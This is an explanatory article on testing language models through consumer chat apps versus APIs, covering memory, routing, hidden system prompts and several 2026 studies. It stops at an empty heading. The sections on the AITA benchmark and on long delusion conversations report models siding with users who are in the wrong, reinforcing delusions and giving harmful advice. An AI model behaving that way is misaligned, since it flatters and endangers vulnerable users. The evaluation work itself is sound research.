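# Testing language models through consumer chat interfaces: memory, session history and page state

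## What a chat product adds to a language model

In chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a person types a message into a website or app and a large language model produces the reply. The model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People who evaluate these products for accuracy, bias or safety can use either the *consumer interface*, which is the website or app that ordinary users see, or the *API* (application programming interface), which lets software send text to a model and get a reply, with settings that the developer chooses.

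When an evaluator types a hundred questions into a chat window, the fortieth answer may depend on the thirty-nine exchanges before it. *Carry-over* is any influence of an earlier test on the result of a later one. To prevent it, evaluators open new chats, clear the history, turn memory off and refresh the page. How well each step works depends on where the product stores its information.

Researchers were resetting chatbots between tests before today's products existed. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's chatbot Meena with several others, including Mitsuku. Forty-three volunteers held 100 conversations with Mitsuku on its free public web app, refreshing the page between conversations to reset it. The study doesn't show what a refresh resets on a current product.

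### Model and system

The *model* is the trained network, and the *system* is the whole product built around it, including hidden instructions, memory, tools and filters. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, then proposed a version of this distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Similarly, under a recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the site *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when further components are added, "such as for example a user interface".

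Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behavior. An evaluator who tests through an app also sees the behavior of the whole system, and the model named in the menu is only one part of it.

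### The path of a message

When a user who once told ChatGPT that they were vegetarian asks it for a dinner recipe, the request goes through a chain of steps before the reply is displayed, most of them invisible to the user. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides this chain into nine layers, from input handling to display.

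The web page sends the typed text to the provider, possibly after some processing, and determines some of the conditions under which the provider handles it. *Page state* is what the open page holds at that moment, such as the current chat, the selected model, the tool switches, drafts and attachments. If the user switched on web search an hour ago and left it on, a request for a recipe may also go out with web search on.

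The product then identifies the account, normally from a login stored in the browser. The account determines the subscription plan. It can also determine which version of the product the user gets, since providers may test different versions on different groups of accounts (A/B testing) or switch on single features for only some accounts.

A chat product also adds *routing*, the provider's choice of which model version or server answers a request. The user's selection only partly determines this choice. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus subscribers who select GPT-6 at the "Medium" thinking level get GPT-6 Sol. During the rollout of GPT-6.2, "Latest" led to GPT-6.2 in accounts with the new menu and to GPT-6 in accounts with the older one, so two evaluators who both report testing "Latest" may have tested different models.

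With the model chosen, the product assembles the *context*: all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. In simplified form,

context = hidden instructions + user settings + remembered information + earlier messages + new message

The hidden instructions, or system prompt, come from the provider. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with such a prompt, which the company updates from time to time. For current models, Anthropic publishes the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in other chats, including those with search turned on. An evaluator who turns on web search in Claude therefore changes the hidden instructions as well as the available tools.

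User settings include custom instructions, in which a user states what the product should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes two forms of remembered information that matter for testing. *Saved memory* consists of facts about the user that the product stores and inserts into later chats. *Chat-history recall* draws on past chats when answering in a new one, without a fixed list of facts that the user can inspect. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

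Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the memory step in its simplest form as

*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*]

Here *M* is the set of stored statements about the user, *q* is the new question, the bars mean that the product joins the two texts end to end, and *p* is the resulting prompt. For the vegetarian user, *M* contains a line such as "the user is vegetarian" and *q* is the request for a recipe. The model gets one more line of text, but the network itself has not changed since the user first mentioned their diet. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, some products, such as ChatGPT, may extract memories at each turn of a conversation, while others, such as Claude, may do so at the end of a session.

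A *chat* is one conversation thread, and the product normally also sends its earlier messages to the model with each new one. The model can respond correctly to a follow-up such as "make it spicier" only because the recipe it refers to is in the context. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single request, including input, output and any intermediate reasoning.

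The model turns the context into a probability distribution over the next token, and a separate rule, the decoding policy, picks one (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). The product repeats this until the reply is complete. Since the rule usually involves some chance, the same context can yield different replies. An evaluator who sees one changed answer after an earlier test therefore cannot tell from that answer alone whether carry-over or chance caused the change. Evaluators also need to know how much answers vary when nothing carries over from earlier tests. *Test-retest agreement* measures how often repeated runs of the same item, under the same conditions, give the same result. Wang and colleagues compute it as the average probability that two runs of an item are both right or both wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in four runs out of five, six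 of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, and the agreement is 60%.

The model may output a request to use a tool, such as a web search, instead of a reply. The system then carries out the search, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. ChatGPT may also use details from memory to word the search query, so a search for restaurants might include the user's diet even if the user didn't mention it in the question.

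Finally, the product may check the reply against safety filters, and it formats the text, adds any citations and displays it. Products may also filter the input before it reaches the model. OpenAI warns that real-time checks on GPT-5.6 sometimes affect legitimate requests. A refusal may therefore come from either the model or a filter.

### What persists between messages

The model itself stores nothing between calls. Lin explains that developers freeze the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) once training ends, and the model does not keep learning while people use it. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the reply as a sample from *f*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *p*), a distribution that depends on the weights θ and the prompt *p*. If an evaluator could hold the weights, the prompt and the decoding settings fixed, an earlier test could not affect the model's output.

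Carry-over must therefore come from something the product stores and reuses, or from a change in which model answers. The vegetarian's recipe depended on stored text, but a change of model can affect results even when chats share no text. ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan automatically switches users to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level when they reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro. An evaluator who reaches that limit halfway through a test would run the second half on a different model, even with a fresh chat for every question and no memory.

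ChatGPT keeps the transcript of a conversation separately from the model that produced it, and can send that transcript to a different model later. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A chat that began on GPT-5.1 Instant continued on GPT-5.3 Instant, which had generated none of the earlier replies.

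Chatting with a model does not change its weights, but providers may use logged chats to train future models. OpenAI may do so with chats from personal ChatGPT accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Test questions could therefore influence a later version of the model, but this training would not affect the next chat.

### The bare API call

An API call leaves out much of what a chat product adds. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, each request is independent by default, so a developer who wants a conversation must send the full history every time. The developer can also write the model's side of that history. Anthropic's example includes a greeting that Claude never produced, and the model continues from there. Evaluators use this to build a *simulated user account*, which is an account or prompt with an invented history or profile. Audit papers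 call it a sock puppet.

OpenAI's guide for developers likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless", but a developer can attach a request to a stored conversation or link it to an earlier response by ID. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, and conversation objects have no such limit. Anthropic has a similar option in beta, with threads that expire five minutes after the last request. In these cases, stored material carries over only if the developer's code calls it back, which an evaluator can check in the code.

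In the consumer interface, the product makes that decision, often without showing it. An API test also leaves out the app's hidden instructions. For example, Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to the API. The API runs on the provider's computers and does not give direct access to the weights, so the provider still controls which servers and model versions handle a request. Wang and colleagues have measured a gap between scores from the API and scores from the consumer interface.

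### Four places where state can sit

Lin suggests asking of any chat product, "Where, in this product, is information actually stored, and how is it reused?" For an evaluator using a consumer interface, there are four such places.

| Place | What it holds | How it can affect a later reply |
|---|---|---|
| The open chat | Earlier messages and attachments in the thread | The product sends them to the model again with each new message |
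| The account | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, connected apps, subscription plan | The product adds personal information to other chats; the plan limits the choice of model |
| The browser | Cookies, logins, site data, page state | It identifies the user and may preserve a choice of model or tools |
| The provider's servers | Model versions, hidden instructions, routing rules, usage counts, filters | The provider changes what answers or what surrounds it |

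The division is based on what an evaluator can act on rather than where the data is stored. Chats and saved memories are also stored on the provider's computers, but users can leave a chat or delete a memory, while they can't choose the provider's routing rules.

Opening a new chat starts a new thread in the same account. Each ChatGPT account has its own chats, memory, settings and subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, so switching accounts changes all of these. Providers also offer a *temporary chat*, which they describe as separate from history and memory, though exactly what they promise varies by product and date. In ChatGPT's current version, a temporary chat never creates memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Some researchers want to include the account's history in the test. In a *field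 evaluation*, real users enter the evaluator's prompts in their own accounts, with whatever memories and settings those accounts have built up.

A *browser profile* is a browser's separate store of cookies, logins and site data. A new profile starts logged out, but signing in to the same account brings back its memories. Wang and colleagues note that a platform may also respond to signals outside its memory settings, such as session tokens (codes that identify a visit) or a browser fingerprint (a combination of technical traits that can make a browser recognizable). They treat this as a possibility to guard against and do not report observing it.

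Wang and colleagues list nine layers and mark two, both on the provider's servers, as unobservable from outside: the exact model weights, and the serving stack, which schedules requests, groups them into batches and caches data. An evaluator can record the model name shown on screen and the time of the test, but cannot verify from the interface that two requests reached the same version of the model.

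## Why evaluators test the consumer interface instead of the API

Many evaluators test the consumer interface because they want to know what users receive. They do this even though the API may seem like a better place to run a test, since it leaves out much of what a chat product adds. A parent who asks ChatGPT about a child's illness reads the reply in the app, and a score measured through the API is only indirect evidence about that reply.

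Medical researchers test the consumer interface to reproduce how people would use the tools. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, which compares ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 100 written cases, used the companies' public websites to match how clinicians would reach the tools. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a study of advice about a childhood bleeding disorder, submitted each question once and used the first reply to approximate a parent's first query.

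*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) applies the argument to shopping advice and to the law. Consumers do not typically use an API to ask which phone to buy. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires its provider to address systemic risks and undergo independent audits. An authority that accused the provider of misleading shoppers would need evidence of what shoppers could see.

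Wang and colleagues use the term *context validity* for whether a measurement made in one setting holds in another. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) can contain realistic questions and still lack context validity if the evaluator runs it in a setting that users never encounter.

The argument for testing the consumer interface applies only to claims about people who use the app. For a company that builds its own service on the API, the API is the relevant product. A researcher comparing two training methods would also prefer to test without the app's hidden instructions.

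### The case for the API

The most obvious reason to use the API is speed. Wang and colleagues chose six general benchmarks that contain 28,659 questions in total. A script can send that many to an API in batches, but on the chat websites the team limited itself to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. One pass through the full set would take about 24 days at that rate, so they used 858 of the questions.

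Providers may also block automation or restrict it in their terms of service. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to automate a browser but could not get their queries through, so they pasted every prompt by hand. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide for researchers who ask models to rate words, warns that chat websites are easy to use but become a burden when researchers have thousands or millions of prompts to enter.

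The API also gives the evaluator more control. A developer can choose the model and often the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. Most chat websites don't offer a temperature setting. According to the same guide, a model's rating of a word in a chat window will also depend on the words it rated earlier. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* withdrew a statement that the model's temperature was zero, because the investigators could not verify this for a consumer website.

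The API's advantage in repeatability depends on which kind of model name the evaluator calls. Some names refer to a dated snapshot, which a later researcher can call again for as long as the provider keeps it available. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a new version without notice. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* used nine dated snapshots and two aliases.

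Testing a model through the API is cheaper and easier to control, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves in the consumer interface. Whether this matters depends on how much the results from the two differ.

### Nine benchmarks through both routes

Wang and colleagues compared consumer chat interfaces with APIs between March 6 and May 24, 2026. They chose seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and matched each one to the API model with the closest documented name. They then sent identical questions through both the interface and the API, five times each.

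Six of their nine benchmarks cover general ability: science questions (ARC), school arithmetic (GSM8K), everyday situations (HellaSwag), academic subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and ambiguous sentences (WinoGrande). The other three are BBQ, which tests reliance on social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, which asks expert-level factual questions; and AITA, which tests sycophancy (the tendency to side with whoever is asking).

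The team turned off memory and chat history, and disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so every Gemini prompt on both routes began with a request not to search. Once every session was ready, the software submitted each question to all of them within seconds, which reduced the chance that a model was updated between the two measurements. The same program scored all the replies. A manual check of 1,280 replies that the program had marked wrong or unreadable confirmed its reading in 98.7% of cases.

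To estimate the average gap, Wang and colleagues fitted a model that in simplified form is

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + benchmark effect + system effect + question effect + error

Here *y* is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one, *x* is 1 for the API and 0 for the interface, and β₁ is the average advantage of the API. The full model also lets that advantage differ between benchmarks. The estimate of β₁ was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). A second method, which resampled questions but kept the nine benchmarks and seven systems fixed, gave 3.2 points and a narrower interval, from 2.8 to 3.6. The wider interval is a better indication of what the advantage might be on a different benchmark.

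All seven systems scored higher through the API, but the gap varied greatly between benchmarks. In the table, a positive gap means a higher score through the API.

| System | Average accuracy gap (points) | Range over nine benchmarks | Test-retest agreement, API | Test-retest agreement, interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | +2.4 | −3.1 to +8.7 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | +4.6 | +0.6 to +19.0 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
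| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.7 | −1.7 to +28.4 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.6 | +0.5 to +10.8 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 to +11.0 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | +4.3 | −0.4 to +19.0 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | +1.9 | −0.2 to +7.8 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The largest gap between API and interface scores was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AITA, a benchmark built from posts on an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of the 100 pairs has an original post, whose author the forum judged to be in the right, and a rewritten version in which the author is in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it sides with the author both times. Haiku passed 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% through the interface. An evaluator who used only the API would have concluded that Haiku usually resists flattering the user, but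 it failed more than half the pairs through the interface.

AITA also accounts for a good part of the overall result. Across the seven systems, the gap averaged 11.9 points on that benchmark and about 2.4 points on the other eight. On ARC and HellaSwag it was too small to distinguish from zero. The choice between the app and the API therefore matters fairly little when testing answers to school science questions, but a great deal when testing sycophancy.

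Wang and colleagues compared API and interface scores for seven systems on nine benchmarks, which gave 63 combinations. The API scored higher in 52 of them, the interface in seven, and four were level. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 42 of the 63 gaps statistically significant. The interface did better in two of those 42, both for GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 93.9% on BBQ through the interface and 91.5% through the API, and about three points higher through the interface on HellaSwag. An evaluator therefore can't convert an API score into an interface score by subtracting 3.4 points.

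Replies through the interface were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the interface. Most of this gap came from the two ChatGPT systems; for the five Claude and Gemini systems it averaged about one point. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where accuracy fell from 94.0% through the API to 75.0% through the interface, and agreement fell from 95.9% to 77.5%. With agreement that low, a single run through the interface would have been a poor guide to how the system performs there.

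### Rankings and version differences

Readers of benchmark results often care less about a score than about which system came first. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the seven systems on the two routes using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. With seven systems, a single swap between neighbors gives 0.96. This is what happened on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5.4 Thinking overtook Gemini 3 Flash Fast in the interface and nothing else changed.

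The mean over the nine benchmarks was only 0.52. It was lowest where the systems were nearly tied, at 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.11 on MMLU, with scores between about 92% and 96%. Some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance, since repeating the API test could also change the order of systems that are a fraction of a point apart. But some reversals involved larger differences. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but scored slightly lower through the interface.

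Wang and colleagues also found that switching from the API to the interface can change scores as much as switching between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. Through the API, those two models differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring which scored higher, and GPT-5.4 Thinking differed by 5.0 points between the API and the interface. The paper says that moving to the interface can lower scores as much as downgrading by a full model version, but this comparison doesn't show that, because the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

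### Attempts to reproduce the interface through the API

Evaluators would have little reason to test the app if they could make the API behave like it by choosing the right settings. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of setting.

For five of the systems, researchers added publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompt to the API requests. This lowered test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%, so system prompts may explain some of the interface's inconsistency.

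They did not explain its accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 individual results in their appendix average 3.8 points before the change and 4.2 after it. The two sets of figures don't match, but neither shows the gap closing.

An average of the same 45 results can mislead, because the API's lead shrinks from 3.4 points to about half a point if gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The added instructions brought API scores down to roughly the level of the interface overall, but often by lowering the wrong scores. GPT-5.3 Instant on HellaSwag scored 88.3% through the plain API and 91.3% through the interface, but its API score dropped to 63.0% with the added instructions. Since the circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, the test can't rule out that the real ones would do better.

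Wang and colleagues tested two decoding settings, also called sampling settings. They varied the temperature between 0 and 0.7 and, separately, top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens. No change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy across four models and two benchmarks.

Finally, they varied how much the model could reason before replying. The effect was significant in only one of eight tests, where GPT-5.4's HellaSwag scores differed by up to 2.2 points.

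The tests of sampling and reasoning are less conclusive than the paper's summary suggests. To save money, the team ran them only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps for these models averaged 2.4 points, and not on AITA or WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps. A difference in reasoning settings could therefore still explain the 19 points that GPT-5.4 Thinking lost on WinoGrande.

### Long conversations about delusions

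Benchmarks made up of single questions with short answers leave out much of what people do with chatbots. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both ChatGPT and the API, using long conversations in which a user shows signs of mania or drifts into conspiracy theories.

Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and easily led. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages, such as a claim that clocks and elevators were responding to the user's thoughts, and ran for 20 turns. Using each opening with two models through two routes gave 56 conversations. For the tests in ChatGPT, research assistants copied each message by hand into a temporary chat on a newly created Plus account, so that one conversation would not affect the next.

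Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject to something safer and referring the user to help). They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and the score is the average total per turn. A reply can contain several instances, so the score can exceed 3. Standard errors are in parentheses.

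| Model and route | Negative score per turn | Positive score per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o through the API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o in the chat interface | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5 through the API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5 in the chat interface | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 showed slightly more in the chat interface, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

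An API test would have made GPT-4o look more dangerous than the product people used. It would also have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, since negative behavior fell by a factor of about 6.5 through the API but about 3.3 in the chat interface.

There were only 14 conversations per condition, and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the combined positive and negative scores), though Kirgis and colleagues found the same overall pattern with each grader. Kimi K2 responds to whatever the chatbot has just written, so one encouraging reply early on can lead to a more deluded user and a different conversation. This is a reasonable way to study spirals, but it may turn a small difference between the routes into a large gap in the final score. For GPT-4o, the gap in escalation and delusion reinforcement was widest at the start and had closed after about turn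 15.

### Content moderation

Lipphardt and colleagues asked whether chat websites moderate replies more heavily than APIs. In one week of October 2025, they submitted 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, on topics including religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and drugs. They opened a new conversation for each prompt and cleared cookies and cache between queries. Two of the researchers then judged together whether the website or the API reply to each prompt was more moderated, for instance through refusals, warnings or evasions. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the replies.

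| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the websites are consistently more restrictive is stronger than their results support. All three judges leaned in that direction, but the human annotators saw no difference in moderation for 90 of the 100 Gemini pairs and 96 of the ChatGPT pairs. GPT-4o's splits of 18 to 9 and 18 to 13 could be due to chance. Only Claude Haiku found a large difference, and its verdicts on ChatGPT matched the humans' in just 14% of cases.

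The team also used a text classifier that labeled each reply separately. It marked 82% of website replies and 58% of API replies as moderated. This difference came entirely from ChatGPT. For Gemini, the classifier marked a larger share of API replies (89%) than website replies (78%) as moderated.

*Dual Standards* collected one reply per prompt from each route, the website and the API, so it can't separate the effect of the route from ordinary variation between runs. It also has no harmless prompts for comparison. Moderation can also change quickly. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) report that the moderation rate for English prompts fell from 90% to 30% in their tests of chatbots on elections. *Dual Standards* does show that the two routes gave visibly different replies. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's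 were shorter on the website.

### Separating the route from chance

To show that the choice of interface affects replies, an evaluator has to find that replies differ more between the API and the chat interface than between repeated runs on the same one. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for GPT-5.3 Instant in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They ran 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, three times through the API and three times through ChatGPT without logging in.

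With web search off, two API runs of the same SafetyBench question gave different answers 4.3% of the time, two ChatGPT runs did so 8.2% of the time, and an API run and a ChatGPT run did so 10.3% of the time. On BBQ, the corresponding figures were 8.9%, 10.0% and 13.0%. Switching between the API and ChatGPT adds some disagreement beyond the chance variation between runs, but most of the disagreement would occur without switching.

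The accuracy gaps were small too. ChatGPT scored 2.6 points below the API on SafetyBench and 2.8 points below on BBQ, where the difference was borderline. Turning on web search lowered accuracy on both routes, but it lowered the API's more on SafetyBench, where ChatGPT then scored higher (84.4% to 80.6%). A report that names the route but not whether search was on could therefore mislead readers about which route scores higher.

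The routes differ far more in their sources than in their answers. When search was on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared on both routes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found something similar with 117 real shopping questions, which they sent to the interface and then to the API a fraction of a second after the interface had answered. They measured the overlap between the websites cited in two replies, *A* and *B*, as

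*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the number of sites in both lists divided by the number in either. For ChatGPT, the interface and the API shared 12.0% of sites on average, compared with 26.0% for two interface replies and 37.9% for two API replies. For Gemini, the figures were 14.8%, 29.8% and 43.0%. The kinds of source differed as well. YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear through Gemini's API than in its app. Someone studying which websites chatbots send people to would get a substantially wrong answer from the API.

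### What could explain the gap

None of these studies could verify that the chat interface and the API lead to the same model. Wang and colleagues matched each system to the closest documented API model and acknowledge that the underlying versions may differ. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, a study of answers to patients' questions about vascular disease and surgery, treats the names on chat websites only as display labels. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested ChatGPT without logging in, the site did not show a model name. They asked the chatbot, which answered "gpt-5.6-luna", but they could not check this and treated the chat interface and the API as separate conditions.

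Kirgis and colleagues had the best grounds for assuming that the API matched ChatGPT, because according to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-5 endpoint they used "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". But they note that the two could still differ in fine-tuning, safety filters or the numerical precision of the weights. ChatGPT could also switch a sensitive conversation to another model, and the researchers found no indication that the API did the same.

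If an app serves a different model under the same name, the API score is still a poor guide to the app's performance, so evaluators still have reason to test the interface. But nobody can conclude from these studies that the app's hidden instructions or filters make a given model less accurate, because the app and the API may be running different models.

The type of account may also affect the results. Wang and colleagues used Claude Pro and Google AI Pro, which individuals can buy, but for ChatGPT they used Enterprise accounts, which are meant for organizations. Their ChatGPT results may therefore not describe what free or Plus users get. Encarnación and colleagues tested a model with the same name without logging in, as a member of the public could. On BBQ, they found that the API did slightly better than the interface, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the interface did better. The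 account type may explain this difference, but the two teams also drew different samples of questions.

These results don't suggest that memory, the most familiar difference between an app and an API, explains the gap. The gaps appeared even though Wang and colleagues had turned memory off, Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats on new accounts, and the other two teams tested ChatGPT without logging in and so had no account memory. Users who have memory on may see a further difference, which none of these tests measured.

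Earlier messages in the same chat could have affected the scores on one benchmark, BBQ. Wang and colleagues state that they opened a new chat for every question, but they report in their appendix that they ran the 200 BBQ questions one after another in a single session with the history present. When they repeated BBQ on two systems with a new chat for each question, the scores barely changed. Claude Haiku went from 84.0% to 83.1%, and GPT-5.3 Instant from 93.9% to 93.7%. Chat history therefore probably did not cause the gap on BBQ, at least for these two systems.

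Newer models have since replaced the ones in these accuracy, delusion and moderation tests. In the vascular study, ChatGPT displayed the model name ChatGPT-5.5-thinking on May 28 and 29, 2026, just after Wang and colleagues finished collecting data, and OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* covers even newer models. The shopping study used newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and still found little overlap between the sources cited through the API and the consumer interface, but it did not measure accuracy. An evaluator who wants to use API scores instead of testing a current app would have to run a sample of the same questions through both again.

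## What published test protocols reset and what they record

An evaluator who uses a consumer chat interface must decide what to clear between questions and which conditions to record. Eight protocols from health and education research, where this kind of testing is common, show how much practice varies, though they are not a representative sample of the literature.

Five of the eight studies put patients' questions to four or five chat products. Miao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, asked about a common vaginal condition. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, asked about shingles. Zuo, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based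 chatbots*, asked about concussion and other brain injuries. Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, asked about heart failure. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, wrote messages from fictional patients choosing between clear aligners and braces.

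*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) compared the tone of two chatbots with that of physicians. *The role of artificial intelligence in medical education* (Koçak, Oğuz and Akçalı, 2025) used the entrance exam for medical specialty training in Turkey. *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations* (Alonso Sousa, Bukhari and colleagues, 2025) used exams from a veterinary school in Hong Kong.

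In the table, "not stated" means that the methods section gives no detail.

| Study | Reset between questions | Memory | Account | Browser and network | Runs per question | Conditions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | New chat | Off where possible | Not recorded | Not recorded | 1 | Displayed name, website, date, place |
| Liang and colleagues | New chat | Off where available | One free account per product | Same computer and browser | 1 | Displayed name, website, plan, date, place |
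| Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan | New chat | Not used | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | Displayed name or mode, date, hours |
| Burns and colleagues | Fresh session | Off | Not stated | Website for ChatGPT, API script for Gemini | 1 | Model name, route, dates |
| Zuo and colleagues | New chat where possible | Off where possible | Not stated | Browser cache disabled where possible | 1 | Displayed name, mode, date, place |
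| Qin and colleagues | New session, fresh tab or the product's own reset | Not stated | Plan recorded | Same computer and network, fixed browser versions | 1 | Plan, search status, browser version, dates, place |
| Koçak and colleagues | New session, history cleared in two products | Not stated | Not stated | Private window, VPN | Not stated | Model name, website, month |
| Alonso Sousa and colleagues | Batches of five questions | Not stated | New account per chatbot | Not stated | Not stated | Model name, free or paid access, months |

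Seven of the eight teams tried to separate each question from the one before it. Four (Burns, Zuo, Qin, Koçak and their colleagues) say they did this to keep an earlier exchange from affecting a later answer, while the other three report opening a new chat for each question without giving a reason. The teams were less thorough about the account and the browser. Only two describe the accounts they used, although saved memories and past chats are tied to the account.

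Zuo and colleagues say they disabled memory "where possible" and noted any product whose memory they could not fully disable. The paper's table of products has no entry for memory, so a reader can't tell which products, if any, still had it on.

### Gaps in the bacterial vaginosis log

Miao and colleagues put 61 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao between July 10 and 14, 2026. They opened a new conversation for every question, kept the first complete reply and repeated a prompt only after a technical failure. Where a product allowed it, they also switched off history, personalization, file tools and optional browsing.

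Their paper is unusual in listing what the log failed to capture:

- free or paid access
- login status, and whether the investigators reused an account
- the device and browser version
- whether the browser window was private
- usage limits, and notices that the product had switched to a fallback model
- temporary changes to the interface

The team did not try to reconstruct these details afterward.

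The log doesn't record whether the investigators stayed signed in to one account. If they did, and a product had no setting to turn memory off, information from the first question could have reached the chat for the sixty-first. If they weren't signed in, there was no account memory to carry it over.

If a product reached its usage limit after 40 questions and sent the other 21 to a weaker fallback model, its answers might get worse near the end. Because the team asked the questions in the same fixed order everywhere, a reader could not tell whether the later questions were harder or the model had changed.

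The study's main comparison is sensitive to such events because the counts are small. Five gynecologists judged 31 of the 305 replies unsafe or potentially unsafe. The best product had four such replies out of 61 and the worst had nine, but the difference was not statistically significant. Miao and colleagues therefore describe their results as a sample of particular replies and do not rank the products.

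Better preparation would have filled some of these gaps. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, a study of hand, foot and mouth disease, lists the access route and plan among the details its investigators recorded before collecting any replies.

### Displayed names in the herpes zoster study

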